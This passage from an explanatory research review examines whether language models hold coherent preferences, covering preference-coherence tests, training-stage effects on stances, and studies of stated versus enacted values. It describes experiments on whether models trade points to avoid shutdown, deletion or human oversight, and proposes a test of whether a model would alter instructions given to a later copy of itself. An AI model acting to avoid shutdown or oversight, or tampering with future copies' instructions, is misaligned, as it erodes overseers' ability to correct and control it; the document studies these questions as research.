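The test counts a drop from 90% to 85% as a failure, even though the model still prefers both steps to the alternative and its majority choices form no cycle. Yet it would give a perfect score to a model that always answered "A", because that model would choose the ladder option 50% of the time at every step. Ajayi and colleagues' criticism is strongest against the claim that coherence grows with model size, but it doesn't show that 40% of the models' preferences are cyclic.

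### The same model before and after training

The ladder experiment included one model at two stages of training. For GLM-4.5 Base, which had only been pretrained, 10.1% of sequences never fell, compared with 70.7% and 79.5% for the two tested settings of the post-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues see this as support for the idea that a base model contains many possible characters and later training selects among them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels, since post-training usually also includes imitation of example answers and training on tasks with checkable solutions. A base model may also do badly because it hasn't learned to answer questions in the required format.

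The earlier *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found instead that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models, like the 165 people in the study, were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights. The two results may differ because the tests measure different behavior. A base model whose answers depend little on a question's content could look consistent by giving similar answers throughout, but it would fail a test that requires its choices to change as an option improves.

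In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the stages of post-training separately. They fine-tuned four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on example answers, then trained them on comparisons using PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. At many points during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

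Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' stances the most, and did so early in training. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and most of that shift happened in the first tenth of training. Training on two common preference datasets, one of them HH-RLHF, usually changed their stances much less, with exceptions such as a 27-point rise in support on climate change with SimPO.

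Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually take a similar stance and differ mainly in style. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. If most conflicting labels are about length and format, they may have little effect on how a model ranks outcomes.

Bhatia and colleagues tested stronger signals by generating a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset labeled the supporting answers as preferred, and the other reversed every label. PPO barely changed the stance of a Llama model that already leaned toward supporting immigration, whichever version was used. DPO raised support by 53 points when the labels favored it, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the labels were reversed. SimPO raised support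 by 15 points. PPO changed stances more when the researchers lowered β.

The same labels can therefore have very different effects depending on the training method and the model's starting tendencies. But each version of the dataset was internally consistent, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't mix supporting and opposing labels in one training run. Mixing them would show more directly whether a model averages conflicting labels or learns separate responses.

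Mazeika and colleagues came closer to training on conflicting labels when they tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model vote as six Americans with different backgrounds, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,200 choices between outcomes. The training target for each choice was the share of votes, so if four of the six citizens chose A, the model was meant to choose A 67% of the time. Under the RLHF power law with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the same split would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of A.

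In one study, researchers report that their method reduced political bias and carried over to new questions. This shows that developers can train one model on divided votes without exaggerating the majority. But the researchers measured accuracy against the majority's choice, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned one averaged ranking or several that it alternates between.

### From stated choices to goals in action

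Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they might seem. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes proofs that, for several kinds of choices, some objective could explain the choices exactly when they pass a particular set of consistency tests. The objective doesn't have to be unique or good. A model that chooses A over B and B over C could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 2 and 1, which would lead to very different decisions about risk.

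Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, because there is no clear reason to expect a model to make the same choices in different roles. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, a model's utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings under different prompts. A good fit to one utility function under a neutral prompt doesn't rule out contextual objectives, such as practical help for tradespeople and caution for parents.

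Models may also state one preference and act on another. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the values models endorsed in ratings, chose when values conflicted, and expressed in spontaneous answers. The pattern of values carried over fairly well from ratings to choices but less well to spontaneous text. In 7 of 17 configurations, the relation between endorsement and choice did not hold across all four sets of situations. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that models' reported values correlated only weakly with the actions they said they preferred. Both studies measured what models wrote about situations, not how they act in situations they can affect.

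*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would trade points in a game against imagined consequences. Models picked a number from 1 to 3 and received that many points, with the goal of getting the most points. Picking 3 also triggered a consequence such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version, picking 2 earned free time instead. A model that preferred to avoid the consequence should give up points once it became severe enough. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed a clear, coherent one, although the paper also gives a slightly lower figure than 5.

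The absence of a trade-off is evidence against strong, general preferences about shutdown or oversight, but it isn't necessarily incoherent. The prompt told the models to maximize points, and a model that always picked 3 was following that instruction. It may also have treated the threat as part of the game, since nothing would actually happen to it.

To test whether a model has one objective across contexts, an experimenter could give it a software task and, during the task, a real chance to change the instructions a later copy of it will receive for an unrelated job. A model with such an objective would have reason to take that chance even if it slowed the current task, while a model whose goals end with the task would not.
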